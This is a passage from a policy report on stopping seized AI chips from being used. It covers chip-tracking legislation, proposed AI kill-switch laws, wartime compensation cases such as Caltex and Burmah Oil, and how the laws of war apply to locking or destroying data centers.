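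Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for the House defense bill in June. Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. It could be a location check, a regular inspection, or a trusted company's confirmation that it still had all its chips.

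Under one clause, the Act may not be read as directing the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) Supporters often cite this clause as ruling out kill switches. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) describes it as ensuring that required mechanisms don't affect how chips work.

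The clause doesn't stop a chipmaker from installing a kill switch, so it isn't a ban, though some supporters call it one. A separate clause preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law, but the Act would leave open whether those powers are enough to require a kill switch.

Critics worry that tracking chips is a first step toward disabling them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the House and Senate versions it examined would have officials study further mechanisms, including ones that slow or shut down a chip. The June text no longer names those mechanisms, but it would have Commerce study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. That could include such mechanisms, though the Act would not require them.

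The Act deals with diversion and covers other kinds of seizure only incidentally, if at all. If an army occupied a data center in a country that was allowed to have the chips, a location check would show that they were still where they should be. If the army took the chips back to its own country, the check might reveal the move, but only if someone reconnected them. The chips would work in either case. The June text also exempts chips inside the United States.

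The location check itself is less controversial in private than in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that a software update could locate a chip to within about 50 miles.

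Inspections would be easier to evade. The blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones. A smuggler who knew the date could borrow chips to show the inspectors.

### Do kill-switch laws cover seizure?

The US kill-switch proposals of 2026 are meant to stop dangerous AI systems, not to deny them to a captor. A bipartisan federal bill proposed in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model. According to James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, it would apply to models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. It would exempt incidents that occur while researchers are testing a model for weaknesses.

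Feldgoise and colleagues also point to Senate bill S. 5417 and to kill-switch legislation from Representatives Thomas Kean and Ted Lieu. Some of these proposals would let officials order a shutdown themselves, but none is a plan for a data center that an enemy has seized.

Such an order would be useful only before the site was captured, because a developer might obey it to avoid a fine of $20 million a day, but an occupying army would ignore it. An order under the House's AI Kill Switch Act could even hinder denial, because it would require the developer to preserve the weights.

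California acted on its own on September 18, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". Feldgoise and colleagues count it among the proposals for stopping harmful incidents, so it isn't a measure against seizure. As the wording suggests, the switch doesn't exist yet.

The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch that same month, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the headline suggests one reason: a British switch would not control superintelligent systems built in the United States. That is a reasonable objection to a national switch for dangerous AI, but it has little bearing on seizure, because a British company could still erase weights in Britain to keep them from a captor, whatever American companies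 were building.

### How have foreign buyers reacted?

China was suspicious of American chips before any law required tracking. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and shutdown features in the H20, soon after the Trump administration announced it would approve exports of the chip to China. The mere suspicion of a shutdown feature therefore threatened sales that the administration wanted to allow.

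China may have had other reasons to object. It wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and a complaint about backdoors gives them a reason to switch. It also opposes US chip controls that have nothing to do with locks. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China's embassy in Washington condemned the plan to add the three bills to the defense bill, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The H20 episode therefore shows that a suspected lock can become a political problem, but not how much it reduces sales.

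A lock might now cost Nvidia little in China. Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there in the last quarter from less advanced chips. Distrust would cost more elsewhere, such as in the Gulf, where governments want large American data centers and would have to depend on a foreign authorizer.

Those buyers might accept a lock if they couldn't get the chips without one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly thinks location checks would let the United States export more freely to countries with a smuggling risk. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, Commerce would consider whether it could relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

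It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much and enough foreign chips are available. The waiver implies that buyers' willingness to accept the requirements depends on their alternatives. They have few for now, because Huawei can't yet supply anything like Nvidia's volume. American chips with a lock would be harder to sell once another country could offer similar chips without one.

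### Who paid for past denial?

In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed three oil companies nothing for terminals the army had destroyed in Manila. On December 25, 1941, as Japanese forces advanced on the city, the army told the companies that it was requisitioning the terminals and would handle any destruction. It demolished them on December 31, while Japanese troops were entering Manila. After the war, the government did pay for the fuel and transport equipment the army had used or destroyed.

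The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that this did not apply because the property "was destroyed, not appropriated for subsequent use". He compared the case to an old rule that lets officials pull down a building to stop a fire from spreading, without paying for it. The letters had used the word "requisitioned", but Vinson treated them as little more than an order to evacuate buildings the army was about to demolish.

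Two of the nine justices dissented. William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, argued that the public should pay whenever the government takes one person's property for the common good, even if it takes the property to destroy it.

The ruling came while oil companies were helping to plan the denial of Middle Eastern oil. Gulf Oil wanted any order to say "requisitioned for destruction". The ruling suggests that this wording would not have secured payment, though a promise of compensation might have.

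The House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* in 1964. British forces had ordered the destruction of oil installations in Burma in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. The companies that owned the installations were registered in Scotland and sued the government there.

The judges held, by three votes to two, that the destruction was lawful but that the government had to pay for it. The Crown has a power to take or destroy property in defense of the country, and the majority found no good reason why one owner should bear a loss incurred for everyone. They made an exception for damage done in battle, but it did not cover wrecking the oil installations, because the aim was to keep the oil from Japan for the rest of the war, not to win a particular fight. The dissenting judges thought that Parliament, not the courts, should decide who is compensated for war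 losses.

Burmah Oil won the legal argument, but Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to compensation before the companies could collect. The Act applies to lawful destruction by the Crown during a war or in contemplation of one, whether the war is past or future.

If the US government destroyed a company's chips during an invasion today, *Caltex* suggests that the company would have no constitutional right to payment, though it might have a claim if the government had first used the data center for its own work. In Britain, the 1965 Act would probably block a claim. Either legislature could still choose to pay.

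*Caltex* rested on imminent danger, so a court might be less forgiving of a false trigger in peacetime. If the chips were only locked, the owner might get them back within days, and the dispute would be over lost business. A contract between the owner and the authorizer could settle in advance who bears the loss.

Whoever pays for mistakes has a reason to prevent them. In the earlier invented example, false triggers of a destructive mechanism cost an expected $200 million a year. If a government could order destruction without paying, it could ignore that loss, and the owner would resist installing the mechanism. If the government had promised full compensation, it would bear the loss itself and be less likely to insist on a mechanism that wasn't worth it.

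### What do the laws of war allow?

The laws of war restrict an army more when it destroys enemy property than when it destroys its own side's. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid destroying enemy property unless it is "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war". The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 puts a similar limit on an occupying army. Neither rule generally stops a country from destroying its own factories before an enemy captures them.

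Additional Protocol I of 1977 goes further for things civilians need to survive, such as food, crops and drinking-water systems. A country defending itself against invasion may destroy these only on its own territory, in areas it still controls, and when military necessity is imperative. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it. A data center would not normally count as essential to survival, but the rule could be relevant if a city's water supply depended on one.

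Commanders can honestly misjudge whether destruction is necessary. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered widespread destruction in northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army, but no large pursuit came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on that charge, because the destruction had seemed necessary to him given the information he had at the time.

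An automatic mechanism would make this kind of judgment harder to defend. Rendulic could explain what he knew when he gave the order, but if a device destroys chips after losing a signal, nobody judges necessity at the time. The people who installed it would have to show that the trigger they chose, years before anyone knew the circumstances, was a good enough sign of necessity.

The location of the data center matters too. If the United States destroyed American-owned chips in another country, the host might regard the act as an attack. If no war had started, the laws of war might not apply, but ordinary law would, including the host's law on property and computer crime. Consent in advance would make the legal position much clearer.

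### What if hospitals use the same data center?

If an invader captured a data center that runs a military AI model and also serves hospitals, a government that then tried to destroy it would be attacking a site under enemy control. Under Additional Protocol I, the site would have to be a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage. A data center running the invader's targeting software would probably qualify. The government would still have to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and could not attack if the expected civilian harm was excessive compared with the military gain.

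A remote lock might not legally count as an attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought disabling a computer amounts to damage if someone has to replace physical parts to get it working again. On that view, destroying chips would be an attack, while letting their licenses lapse might not be. The manual isn't binding, and governments disagree about where to draw the line.

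Hospitals have special protection, which the *Tallinn Manual* extends to computers and data that are an integral part of their work. A commercial data center doesn't gain that protection just because a hospital rents space there. But a government that knew its lock would stop hospital computers would find it hard to justify ignoring them. Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give indirect harm, such as a patient's death after a hospital loses access to its systems.

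A narrow lock would avoid much of this harm. If it affected only AI chips, ordinary servers would keep running, so doctors might lose a tool that reads scans but keep their patients' records. The authorizer could also give the hospitals' chips separate keys and continue to license them after the seizure. But the captor could use those chips itself, so the owner would have to keep the exempt group small. If hospitals needed 500 of the site's 100,000 chips, exempting them would leave the captor at most 0.5 percent of the site's computing power.
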